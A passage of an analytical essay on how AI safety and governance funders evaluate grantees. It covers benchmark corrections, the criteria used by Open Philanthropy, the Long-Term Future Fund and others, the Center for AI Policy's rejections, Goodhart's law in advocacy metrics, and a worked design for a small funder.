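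Epoch AI made a larger correction on 12 June 2026, when it released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. The wiki systems-analysis.ru lists 135 of the 350 problems as corrected and 12 as removed. Models' scores rose, while their rankings stayed broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. A forecast made before June about FrontierMath scores could now come true partly because Epoch corrected the problems.

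The number of corrections is a poor measure, because a group could score higher by making more errors. But a group that has published for years without correcting any may not be looking for them. An evaluator can ask how soon the group disclosed a mistake after finding it, whether it said how much the mistake changed the results, and whether outsiders can rerun the analysis. METR does well on the last two, since it publishes its code and data and keeps a dated log of changes.

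An organisation that is open about its errors may still not be open about its funding. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, and in January 2025 Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open about this with the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

The evaluator should also check whether a correction reaches the people who use the data. Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026) republished Epoch's scores for a wider audience. An archived copy, last updated the day before the correction, still describes the old set of 300 problems. An evaluator who counted reuse would credit Epoch for that copy, but an official relying on it would have the wrong scores.

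## How do funders judge these organisations now?

An organisation can publish its citations, accepted edits or Brier scores, but its survival depends on how a few donors judge them. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy (CAIP), counted five main institutional funders of AI safety work. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) is by far the largest. The Long-Term Future Fund pools money from many donors. The Survival and Flourishing Fund mainly distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors, and Macroscopic Ventures makes its own grants. All but Macroscopic have described their methods in some detail.

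| Funder | Who decides | What applicants can learn in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Staff, who recommend grants to donors | Six criteria, without weights |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Fund managers, who score each application | The scale and the passing score |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Several recommenders, then the donors | The procedure, but not each recommender's standards |
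| Longview Philanthropy | Staff, who recommend grants to donors | Some of the questions staff ask |

### Criteria, scores and recommenders

*Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* lists the six criteria staff considered: the applicant's theory of change, track record and strategic judgement, the project's risks and cost-effectiveness, and whether the size of the grant suited the programme. Staff judged each application as a whole. Only the track record depends mainly on past work. The other criteria concern plans and people, so careful assessors could easily disagree about them.

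The criteria may now apply to fewer grants. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* says that the round closed on 25 January 2026 and that staff will spend more time finding gaps in the field themselves. The organisation will probably invite applications again but hasn't decided when. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, wrote in the *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that it has no single theory of change for AI and backs several. He and Emily Oehlsen had earlier written in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it tests different theories of change and adapts to what it learns. That is sensible under uncertainty, but they didn't say what result would make them abandon a theory.

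Other criteria in the same field are more specific. For a programme on using AI in forecasting, Coefficient Giving asked how likely a project was to succeed and how much it could affect high-stakes decisions, then listed signs of likely success, such as a record of building products with many users. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, has five criteria, including how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without its money. An applicant who sees this counterfactual question in advance can collect evidence on it.

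At the Long-Term Future Fund, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5, and other managers may add scores. The fund approves the grant if the average passes a threshold, which was historically between 2.0 and 2.5 and later rose to 2.9. A project that averaged 2.6 would have received money at the old threshold but not at the new one. The managers have no shared list of what earns a point, so the same score may mean different things from different managers.

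At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each recommender uses software to say how valuable another dollar would be to each applicant, and how quickly that value falls as the applicant receives more. The software simulates how the recommenders would divide the money, and the donors make the final decisions. Compared with averaging the recommenders' views, this design favours applicants whom at least one recommender strongly supports over those whom nobody dislikes.

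| Invented applicant | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

With a threshold of 2.9, the Long-Term Future Fund would support B and reject A. Under the other system, A would have a good chance of funding because Judge 1 would support it. If a few unusual projects produce most of the field's impact, backing A may be the better policy. But if Judge 3 had scored A at −5 because she thought it would do harm, a system that relies on one person's enthusiasm could fund something dangerous. That risk matters in a field where it is so often unclear whether a project helps or harms.

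Longview says its grant recommendations include quantitative predictions of the main outcomes and how likely they are. Donors can later check these against what happened. It isn't clear whether Longview also makes predictions about the projects it turns down.

### The refusals that closed the Center for AI Policy

CAIP asked all five funders for money, did not get enough, and stopped work in 2025. Green-Lowe then published parts of their replies. He had an obvious interest in showing that the funders had judged his group badly, and they have not published their own files on CAIP. But he sent the five funders a draft beforehand. Several people offered corrections, and he wrote that none of them changed his main point.

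| Funder | Reasons it gave CAIP |
|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | Too little counterfactual impact for a lobbying group, doubts about its political aptitude, and a lobbying record that was better than expected but not strong enough |
| Longview | More promising opportunities in AI policy than its donors could fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund | None, in a standard letter that blamed the number of applications |
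| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Stronger applications from other policy groups, some of which had done more to change policy |
| Macroscopic Ventures | None, beyond having discussed the application with advisers |

Open Philanthropy wrote the most detailed letter. It praised CAIP's policy ideas and explained that money for lobbying groups was especially scarce. CAIP was a 501(c)(4), a type of American non-profit that may lobby without the limits that apply to ordinary charities, but gifts to it aren't tax-deductible. Green-Lowe read the refusal as a choice to fund more researchers instead. The letter is at least as consistent with Open Philanthropy having compared CAIP with other lobbying groups competing for a small, separate pool of money.

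Green-Lowe's main complaint was that the letter contained no scores or benchmarks. He wanted to know how many bills CAIP should have edited for $2 million, how many news stories it should have got, and how the funder weighed political aptitude against impact. He found only about three of the six criteria in the letter, and nothing on strategic judgement, risk or scale. People disagree about whether funders should publish such targets, as the next section discusses. Either way, CAIP couldn't challenge the funder's view of its counterfactual impact without knowing which results the funder had credited to others.

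Open Philanthropy may have had good reasons for saying so little. If congressional staff had privately told it that CAIP irritated their offices, it could hardly have quoted them. A frank account of a small group's political weaknesses would also have described identifiable people. But Open Philanthropy could still have said, for example, that it had asked six congressional staff about AI policy and only one had mentioned CAIP.

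One of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders said he wasn't a Washington insider and mainly relied on what people there had told him. Asking insiders is reasonable, but if several recommenders asked the same few people, their low opinions together are little more evidence than one low opinion.

The Long-Term Future Fund turned CAIP down in March 2024, and a year later one of its managers gave Green-Lowe a more specific objection. He thought CAIP blurred the difference between unreliable AI and AI that might kill everyone, and worried that it would soften its message to gain influence. Green-Lowe pointed to three articles CAIP had published that openly stated the risk of extinction, but says the manager didn't respond to them. This is the only objection in the published exchanges that an outsider could test, by reading a sample of CAIP's articles and counting how many describe that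 risk clearly.

A donor can learn little about an applicant's quality from another funder's refusal. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy wrote in an online discussion around the end of 2024 that his organisation declined most of the opportunities it saw, often because it was the wrong funder or had other priorities that quarter. He added that most guesses he had seen about its reasons were wrong. He was writing generally, not about CAIP, whose refusal letter included criticism of its performance.

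Donors' preferences also affect which groups get funded. Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but the foundation Good Ventures provides most of the money. Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He added that his team recommended such work to other donors and that good proposals were scarcer than money. A critic replied that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, which Muehlhauser denied, including for his own team. Berger's letter later reported that other donors supplied over $200 million of the more than $1 billion the whole organisation directed in 2025, or roughly a fifth. A group that Good Ventures won't fund therefore has a much smaller pool to draw on, however well it meets the six criteria.

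Green-Lowe also checked the funders' staff pages and LinkedIn profiles. He found almost nobody working on AI who had made grants outside effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and thought that few had worked in politics. Coefficient Giving has since hired Caleb Watney to run its US AI policy grants. Watney co-founded the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026) praises the think tank's "counterfactual policy impact", the quality it had found lacking in CAIP, but gives no example. The praise may be deserved, but outsiders can't tell from the announcement what counts as counterfactual policy impact.

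### Attempts to put numbers on the field

Funders rely on judgement partly because they get little feedback. Campos and Schiff argue in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that donors who want to prevent rare catastrophes must use indirect indicators, and that which indicators they choose depends on what they believe makes a catastrophe more likely. Siméon Campos founded SaferAI, one of the raters in the section on company ratings, so he also knows the problem from the grantee's side.

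Their main example is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI, agreed in 2017. Critics say it helped OpenAI speed up AI progress and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, so the grant made little difference to progress but gave Open Philanthropy some influence over safety. If the defenders are right, the grant's value depends almost entirely on that influence. An evaluator should then look for decisions at OpenAI that the influence changed, but both sides mostly argue about progress.

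One proposed unit is the "micro-doom", a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe. A project that cut the risk by 0.01 percentage points would avert 100 micro-dooms, and a funder could compare projects by micro-dooms averted per dollar. Green-Lowe heard the idea from a manager at the Long-Term Future Fund. When he asked again in 2025, the manager had come to think that the estimates were too difficult to get right and that funders mostly had to make qualitative guesses.

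The researcher Nuño Sempere reviewed groups including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Future of Life Institute in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021). He listed the questions someone would have to answer to estimate each group's impact, but did not give figures that would let a donor rank them. He warned readers not to base decisions on the results. By his own count, he had made significant errors in two similar earlier reviews, on two of 24 grants in one and on at least three of ten prize-winning essays in the other.

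For *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (2022), he asked six researchers only how valuable nine of the grants were relative to one another. Relative estimates are easier because judges don't have to say how much a grant reduced the risk of catastrophe. They also expose inconsistency. If a judge says that grant A was worth three of B, and B worth four of C, she should also say that A was worth 12 of C.

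The judges still disagreed widely. Sempere thought the procedure useful for quick evaluations and for finding disagreements, but for important decisions recommended slower methods, such as modelling how each grant was supposed to have its effect. Even when judges agree on which of two grants is more valuable, it can matter if they disagree about how much more. If grant A costs ten times as much as grant B, a judge who thinks A is three times as valuable should fund B, while a judge who thinks A is thirty times as valuable should fund A.

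### Asking grantees, or scoring countries

The European AI & Society Fund, which pools money from several foundations, supports civil-society groups working on AI policy. Unlike the funders above, it has published indicators for judging its programme after the money is spent. It asks whether a larger and more diverse range of groups understand AI and bring evidence from the people they represent. It also asks whether these groups have advocacy skills and form coalitions, and whether policymakers recognise their expertise and adopt their recommendations. Other indicators assess the fund itself, including how much paperwork it imposes.

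The European AI & Society Fund's *Impact report* (2023) applies these indicators to 16 organisations, based on their own reports. All of them said policymakers consulted them and the grant had increased their capacity. Grantees hoping for renewal have little reason to say anything else. The fund also collected comments on its own performance and published them anonymously, which probably made them franker. One group said it had received only half of what it asked for, which significantly reduced its plans.

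The most specific claim is the fund's report that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties found technical errors in the European Commission's draft request for AI standards, that no other organisation had raised them, and that the Commission corrected them. An evaluator could check all three parts by comparing the two versions of the request with other groups' submissions.

The fund's biggest successes were positions that the European Parliament adopted on the AI Act in June 2023. The fund's report appeared in October, before the final negotiations with national governments, and each of the positions below ended up narrower in the law.

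| What Parliament voted for in June 2023 | What the final Act contains |
|---|---|
| A ban on live facial recognition in public spaces | A ban on police use, with exceptions such as searching for kidnap victims |
| A ban on emotion recognition in policing, border control, workplaces and education | A ban only in workplaces and education, with medical and safety exceptions |
| A ban on predictive policing | A ban on predicting that a person will offend solely from profiling or personality traits |
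| Human-rights assessments by organisations that use high-risk AI | Assessments by public bodies and some private ones, such as certain lenders and insurers |

Most of these are still gains compared with having no rule, but a funder that finished its assessment in October 2023 would have recorded them at their strongest. The report also counts recommendations on AI liability that the Commission accepted, but the Commission later withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive.

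*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026) scores whole countries, partly on the work of their civil-society groups. Its researchers recorded 615 initiatives by these groups. For each country, they noted up to six initiatives in each of four policy areas, and the share of the area's topics that each initiative addressed. The country's score for an area is the average share, cut by three-quarters if there is only one initiative, by half if there are two and by a quarter if there are three.

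Because the score is an average, it can fall when civil society does more. Suppose a country has four initiatives on trust and safety, each addressing four of the seven topics. Its score is 4/7, or 0.57. If a fifth initiative starts and addresses only one topic, the score falls to 0.49. The country's overall score falls by only about a fifth of a point out of 100, because civil-society engagement makes up 10% of the total.

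Government policy makes up 60% of the index score and wider conditions, such as the rule of law, another 30%. Adeleke and colleagues gave civil society a low weight because its influence on formal policy is indirect and the data are patchy. An audit found that the ranks of some countries, mostly in the middle of the table, depend heavily on such choices. A funder could still use the data on initiatives to find countries where few groups work on AI. It shouldn't use them to judge grantees, because the index records that an initiative exists without assessing whether it worked.

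### Does any of these methods pick better grants?

No funder seems to have published a comparison between the AI governance projects it supported and those it rejected. The nearest evidence comes from looking back at past grants, as Sempere did in 2021 with those the Long-Term Future Fund made in 2018 and 2019. Most of those grants were not for governance. He judged that about half had gone as well as expected or better and about a quarter had disappointed, and he found too little information to judge the rest. He worked alone from public sources, and his results don't show whether the rejected applicants would have done worse.

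When Open Philanthropy's staff recommend a grant, they often write down forecasts, such as the probability that the grantee will reach a milestone within a year, and they later score some of them. Its 2022 review, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, covered 743 scored predictions. Their average Brier score was about 0.22, only a little better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. The staff member who made a prediction usually scored it too, and the scored predictions weren't a random sample. Even a perfect score would show only that staff can predict what their grantees will do, not that the milestones mattered or that another applicant would have achieved less.

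Berger takes a longer view in his letter. He reports that Coefficient Giving's global health grants had saved over 100,000 lives, and that its AI safety work had helped to start a field and had funded people who went on to do influential work. The AI safety claim is harder to turn into a measure of success. His best example is MATS, which was a side project run by students when it received its first Coefficient Giving grant, of $250,000, in 2019. He adds that many of the most important grantees didn't look promising at first. If so, a system that gave heavy weight to track record would have missed them. But he doesn't say how many equally unpromising projects failed.

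Research on science funding offers better data, though on a different kind of work. Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) studied more than 130,000 grants from the US National Institutes of Health, which fund medical research. Projects with better reviewer scores produced more publications and citations, even after allowing for the applicants' earlier records. But when Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers assess 25 applications that had all eventually won funding from the same institutes, ratings of the same application were no more alike than ratings of different applications. These results suggest that experts can separate strong proposals from weak ones but can't reliably rank the strong ones. The difference between 2.8 and 3.0 at the Long-Term Future Fund may therefore mean very little.

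The fund could check its choices with a near-miss comparison like the one proposed for fellowships, because it already has the scores. It would compare funded projects with narrowly rejected ones that found money elsewhere, and someone who didn't know the scores would judge what each project had achieved after two years. Rejected projects that find another funder are probably stronger than those that close, as CAIP did, so the comparison would tend to understate how well the fund chooses.

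## How can indicators be combined without rewarding the wrong work?

None of the funders that turned down CAIP shared a score with it. CAIP's director, Jason Green-Lowe, thinks funders should score every application against a published rubric that lists the criteria, the points each is worth and what an applicant must do to earn them. Some AI grantmakers think this would do more harm than good.

### The argument over rubrics

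Green-Lowe had spent five years at HomeBase, which ran yearly grant competitions for homelessness services in about 30 counties in the western United States. A programme that moved people into housing could earn up to eight points for providing as many homes as it had pledged, three for enrolling clients in health insurance and two for helping them raise their incomes. Independent judges marked whatever staff couldn't count, and everyone could see the final scores.

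He argues that a rubric reduces bias, because a grantmaker who wants to fund a favourite has to write down a score she knows is false. He says a rubric also lets applicants plan, and that he might have declined the job or changed what CAIP did if he had known in 2023 what funders expected for their money. He would let a grantmaker overrule the total score if she explained why.

One grantmaker objected that if meetings earned points, advocates would book hundreds of them with unimportant staffers. Green-Lowe replied that funders could add a factor for the quality of meetings, and keep adding factors until the score reasonably approximated what they wanted. He compared this to a restaurant inspector's checklist, which works because restaurants can't easily look clean without cleaning.

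The comparison works for kitchens and homes because the inspector can see nearly everything she cares about, but a meeting with a staffer is several steps away from a law. If the score includes a factor for quality, somebody has to judge it, and often only the advocate and the staffer were in the room. If advocates mark their own meetings, the scores will drift upwards. If the funder asks its contacts in Washington instead, it is again relying on the informal judgement that Green-Lowe dislikes.

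Green-Lowe's point about bias holds despite the objection, because a funder can publish its criteria and record its reasons without setting a target for meetings. For example, the criteria could include evidence that an office changed a text on the applicant's advice. But he also wanted to know how many bills CAIP should have edited for $2 million, and a published answer would have encouraged advocacy groups to collect trivial edits.

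Cost is a poor reason for a large funder not to use rubrics. Green-Lowe estimated that about half a percent of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI governance would pay a couple of full-time staff to write them. Still, nobody has shown that rubrics lead to better grants in this field, and the medical reviewers in Pier's study disagreed widely about the same applications even though they used the same criteria.

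### Three ways a measure goes wrong

The grantmaker's worry is an example of Goodhart's law. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical patterns tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. He was writing about the money supply, but people now apply the idea to any measure that stops tracking what it was meant to measure once somebody is rewarded for raising it. This happens for at least three reasons, which need different remedies.

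| Cause | What an advocacy group might do if meetings earned money | What the funder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy cases | Meet only offices that already agree with it | Record each office's position before the first meeting |
| Shifting effort | Hold more and shorter meetings, and draft fewer bills | Keep the count out of funding decisions, and read some of the uncounted work |
| False reporting | Log a chat in a corridor as a meeting | Check a random sample against calendars and emails |

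False reporting is dishonest, but choosing easy cases and shifting effort towards what is measured are not. A group can end up choosing easy cases without meaning to, because friendly offices answer emails first, and staff who shift their effort are doing what the funder seems to want. False reporting is also the easiest of the three to catch. If 20 of 200 claimed meetings never happened, a random check of 20 has almost a 90% chance of finding at least one of them. The same check would not reveal a problem if a group had held 200 real meetings with people who already agreed with it.

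Charity evaluation provides a well-documented example of an indicator that rewards the wrong things. American donors have often judged charities by their overhead, the share of spending that goes on administration and fundraising. In the early 2000s Mark Hager, Kennard Wing and colleagues examined the tax returns of more than 220,000 charities. More than a third of those that raised at least $50,000 in donations reported no fundraising costs, which is hard to believe. Some of the charities they studied closely had computers that didn't work and staff who lacked the training their jobs required. Confusion about accounting rules may explain some of the false figures, and a charity short of money may have bad computers whatever its donors want. But donors who chose the charities with the lowest overhead were often choosing those with the least accurate accounts, or those that had cut spending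 they needed.

The evidence about think tanks is thinner. Bressan and Hoxtell's interviewees complained that funders' requirements often lead them to prioritise what is easy to count, such as studies and website visits. This shows that funders' demands affect what think tanks measure, but not that their research got worse.

Adding more indicators doesn't help if they all measure the same step. Governments often check whether organisations have published principles or completed risk assessments but seldom check what happened as a result, according to Think Digital Partners' *Ada Lovelace Institute calls for stronger measurement of public sector AI governance* (2026). An index built from ten checks on principles and risk assessments would measure paperwork more precisely but still wouldn't measure its effects.

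### Should funders judge the advocate instead?

In an influential 2011 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, Steven Teles, a political scientist, and Mark Schmitt, who had worked for a large foundation, argued against scoring campaigns. They compared the American campaigns for health care reform and for a cap on greenhouse gas emissions, which both had years of preparation, ample money and broad coalitions. Congress passed the health care law in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought the difference might be mainly luck. They also pointed out that tactics lose their effect. Flooding Congress with phone calls used to work, but became nearly useless once everyone did it, so a funder with a list of best practices could pay for methods that opponents have already learned to counter.

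They advised funders to judge organisations over many years rather than by single campaigns. A good advocacy group can read changes in politics and adapt to them, and others in its field listen to it. To judge these qualities, grant officers should follow the politics closely and read what their grantees write, much as an intelligence analyst weighs sources she knows to be biased. Some signs of a good group would look bad on a scorecard. For example, a group that keeps losing young staff to more prominent organisations may be training people for the whole field.

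Peter Levine, in *how to evaluate advocacy*, praised the paper but noted that it was "largely free of data and citations". The two campaigns are good evidence that a win is a poor indicator of skill, but they don't show that a grant officer can recognise skill.

The consultancy Redstone Strategy Group made this point in the Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy*. It cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's finding that experts develop reliable intuition only where, as in chess, events are regular enough to predict and people get long practice at learning the patterns. Teles and Schmitt themselves describe politics as a field where luck plays a large part and results take decades, which suggests that grant officers meet neither condition.

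Relying on trust also favours people the funder already knows. On Think Tanks' *The never-ending impact discussion* (2025) draws on interviews with several funders of the same organisation and describes two broad types. Some start from shared principles and describe their work as "betting on the person". Others, such as government aid agencies, need indicators because they have to report to ministries and parliaments. Funders of the first type tend to be flexible and patient, but they expect their grantees to agree with them. In AI governance, where a handful of funders consult many of the same insiders, a capable group outside that circle could stay unfunded for years.

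Redstone's alternative is a more formal version of expert judgement. The funder scores nine conditions from 1 to 5. Three concern whether the issue can get onto the agenda: working institutions, an open political moment and a feasible solution. Five concern whether lawmakers will adopt the policy: a flexible plan, strong campaign leaders, influential allies, public support and champions among the decision-makers. The last is whether officials will be able and willing to carry the policy out. The funder averages the scores within each stage, turns each average into a probability and multiplies the probabilities for the stages still to come. The funder does this twice, with and without the grant, to estimate what the grant adds.

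Suppose a bill is already on the agenda, and the funder divides each average score by five to get a probability. The five adoption scores average 3 without the grant and 4 with it, so the probability of adoption rises from 0.6 to 0.8. If the implementation score is 3 either way, the chance of success rises from 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% to 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%, a gain of 12 percentage points. But if the funder had put the average without the grant at 3.5, the gain would be only six points. Since a change of half a mark halves the estimated gain, the method is too rough to decide between similar applications, but it can still show which assumption a decision depends on.

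Teles and Schmitt anticipated part of this argument. In a reply to other evaluators in the Stanford Social Innovation Review, they mentioned a planning guide with 43 components to pick from, and said that anyone using it relied on her own judgement to choose them. They were right, but if the judgement is written down, someone else can check it later.

Evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, an American funder of education reform, also answered Teles and Schmitt in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They agree measures with a grantee before the work starts and let the grantee amend them later. This is a sensible compromise, but their example is less persuasive. The foundation paid for a report on keeping good teachers, expecting it to raise awareness and get people to engage with it, and measured these outcomes by media coverage and downloads. Download counts are among the "vanity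 metrics" that Teles complained about in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Better evidence came when the US education secretary cited an earlier report by the same grantee in a speech.

In the Firetail interview, Teles said he would want to know what an organisation measures to improve its own work, but he worried that the exercise turns into an audit once a donor looks at those figures. A funder can reduce this risk by deciding in advance which records affect funding and which are only for learning.

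### Why one scale doesn't fit every kind of work

Even honest figures can mislead a funder who puts every grantee on the same scale.

| Kind of work | When a result might appear | Who could see it | A rare large success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowships | Within about two years | Anyone who looks up the alumni | A former fellow runs the staff of an important committee |
| Advocacy | Months to many years | The public sees votes, but seldom the reasons for them | A binding law |
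| Standards | Five years or more | The public sees the published text, but not who changed it | A testing clause that most companies follow |
| Private dialogue | Possibly decades | Mostly the participants | Two governments step back from a crisis |

A funder that ranked all four by visible results after two years would choose fellowships almost every time, even if a dialogue was worth far more. It could try to correct for this by converting everything into one unit, such as the micro-doom, but reasonable people's estimates of how many micro-dooms a law or a dialogue averts could easily differ by a factor of ten. An error that large would hide any difference between two good advocacy groups.

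It is better for a funder to divide its budget between kinds of work before comparing organisations. It writes down its reasons for the split and reconsiders them every few years. Within each kind of work, it compares advocacy groups with other advocacy groups and fellowships with other fellowships. The split is still a guess, but critics can see the reasons and dispute them. A small funder that supports only one dialogue has nothing to compare it with, so it needs to write down beforehand what it expects the dialogue to achieve.

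### When most grants show nothing

Teles and Schmitt also recommend "spread betting": funding many organisations and strategies, accepting that most will seem wasted, and judging the whole portfolio over as long a period as possible. In *Reflections on my time on the Long Term Future Fund*, a former manager of that fund picked out seven grantees, including a prediction market, a podcast, a maker of videos and a forecasting tournament. Choosing all of these by one formula would have been hard.

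This approach may need many grants to distinguish a good funder from a poor one. Suppose, for illustration, that each grant has a 5% chance of a large success if the funder is good and a 2% chance if it is poor. The chance that none of 20 grants succeeds is then about 36% (0.95²⁰) for the good funder and 67% for the poor one. If an outsider began with even odds on which kind of funder this was, 20 failures would lower the probability that it was the good one only to about 35%. Lowering it to about 13% would take 60 failures.

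Looking at the whole portfolio stops a good funder from giving up too early, but it also protects a bad one from criticism for a long time. Funders need indicators they can check before a large success arrives.

Funders also need to keep tracking a policy after it is adopted. Teles and Schmitt contrast the American tax reform of 1986, which was gradually undone over the following years, with airline deregulation, which lasted. A funder could schedule a check, say three years after any win, on whether the rule still exists and whether anyone enforces it.

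### A design for a small funder

One design combines a few counts that are easy to collect, one sign that someone else used the work, a dated prediction and an occasional case study by an outsider. In the example below, which uses invented figures, a funder gives two-year grants to a research group, an advocacy group and an organiser of private dialogues.

| | Research group | Advocacy group | Dialogue organiser |
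|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | $1 million | $600,000 | $400,000 |
| Cheap counts | 14 reports, 9 requests for advice | 180 meetings, 12 edits proposed | 4 meetings, 19 of 24 participants returned |
| Sign of use by others | A regulator's draft guidance repeats its definition of an AI incident | Lawmakers' offices accepted 3 edits | A former minister briefed her government on one session |
| Prediction | The final guidance will use the definition | A clause on incident reporting will pass committee | Officials from both countries will ask for the group's draft text |
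| Chance with the grant | 40% | 25% | 30% |
| Chance without it | 25% | 15% | 10% |
| Harm to watch for | A loose definition lets companies report less | The bill becomes a party issue | Dangerous technical details spread |
| Did it happen? | Yes | Yes | No |

The counts are meant to show that a grantee is working, and the funder should tell grantees that higher numbers will not be rewarded. If the advocacy group's meetings fell from 180 to 20, the funder would have reason to phone and ask why.

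The sign of use must be an action by someone outside the organisation. Bressan and Hoxtell describe a think tank whose staff rate each activity by whether it gave decision-makers new knowledge, changed their attitude or changed their behaviour. The scale is useful, but staff rate their own work. A funder could accept only changes in behaviour, and ask for the name of someone who could confirm them in confidence.

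A member of the funder's staff writes the predictions before any money goes out. The two probabilities also give a rough idea of how much credit the grant deserves for a success. Of 100 cases like the research group's, 40 would succeed with the grant and 25 would succeed without it, so the grant would be responsible for 15 of the 40 successes, or about 38%. This assumes that the forecasts are right and that a grant never makes success less likely. The same calculation gives 40% for the advocacy group.

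The predictions test the funder's judgement more than the grantee's. Their average Brier score is (0.36 + 0.56 + 0.09) / 3, or about 0.34, which is worse than the 0.25 the funder would get by always answering 50%. Three predictions are too few to mean much, but 50 would show whether the funder knows what its grants are likely to achieve. Grantees shouldn't be rewarded for beating a prediction, or they will argue for low ones.

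The funder also shouldn't rank the three grants by the probabilities alone. The dialogue grant was expected to add 20 percentage points for $400,000, or five points per $100,000, compared with about 1.5 for the research group and 1.7 for the advocates. But officials asking for a draft is a much smaller step than a legislative committee passing a clause.

For the case study, the funder picks one large grant at random, because grantees would choose their best, and pays an outsider to find out what the grantee changed. The outsider signs a confidentiality agreement, reads the dated emails and drafts, interviews people who might disagree with the grantee, and reports conclusions without naming officials. The funder should pay for the study on top of the grant. Only one of the think tanks Bressan and Hoxtell interviewed had ever hired an outside evaluator, and only once, probably because of the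 cost.

Harms get their own row because a measurement system built around goals tends to miss them. Teles and Schmitt complained that most evaluation tools measure progress and neglect the opposition a campaign provokes. An early win can increase that opposition by alerting opponents. Each grantee also writes a short yearly note on what failed. The funder promises that no one will lose a grant for an honest note, but says that a grantee who hides a serious harm might.

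Suppose keeping the records costs each of the three grantees $5,000 in staff time and the case study costs $40,000. The total is $55,000, just under 3% of the $2 million in grants. The study's value depends on the decision it could change. If it has a one-in-four chance of moving a $600,000 renewal to a group that would achieve 50% more with the money, it is worth about 0.25 × $300,000 = $75,000. For a $100,000 renewal it would be worth only about $12,500, so the funder should leave small grants out of the draw.

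### When the counts and the case study disagree

The advocacy group is chosen at random. Its record looks good on paper, with 180 meetings, three accepted edits and a clause that passed committee when it had seemed unlikely to.

The outsider finds otherwise. A committee staffer shows her a draft that already contains the reporting clause and is dated two weeks before the group's first email. Two of the three accepted edits corrected cross-references. In the spring the group had paid for advertisements criticising two undecided members of the committee, and both then came out against the bill.

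The funder should first show the group these findings, without the names, and ask it to respond. The group may have phoned the staffer before it sent the first email, which would weaken the evidence from the draft. The evidence of harm is already weaker, because the two members might have opposed the bill without the advertisements. An outsider can also be wrong, especially if her sources dislike the group.

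If the group has no good answer, the funder should believe the study on influence. The meeting count showed only that the group was busy, and the clause had a 15% chance of passing without the grant. Adding a quality score for meetings to next year's form would be a mistake, because the group would fill it in just as confidently.

Renewal then depends on how the group responds. Suppose it accepts that the advertisements may have backfired and proposes to spend the next year drafting text for two offices that have asked for help. That is the adaptability Teles and Schmitt want funders to look for, and a smaller one-year grant with a new prediction would be reasonable. If the group instead points to its 180 meetings and plans more advertisements, the funder should offer the money to another advocacy group.
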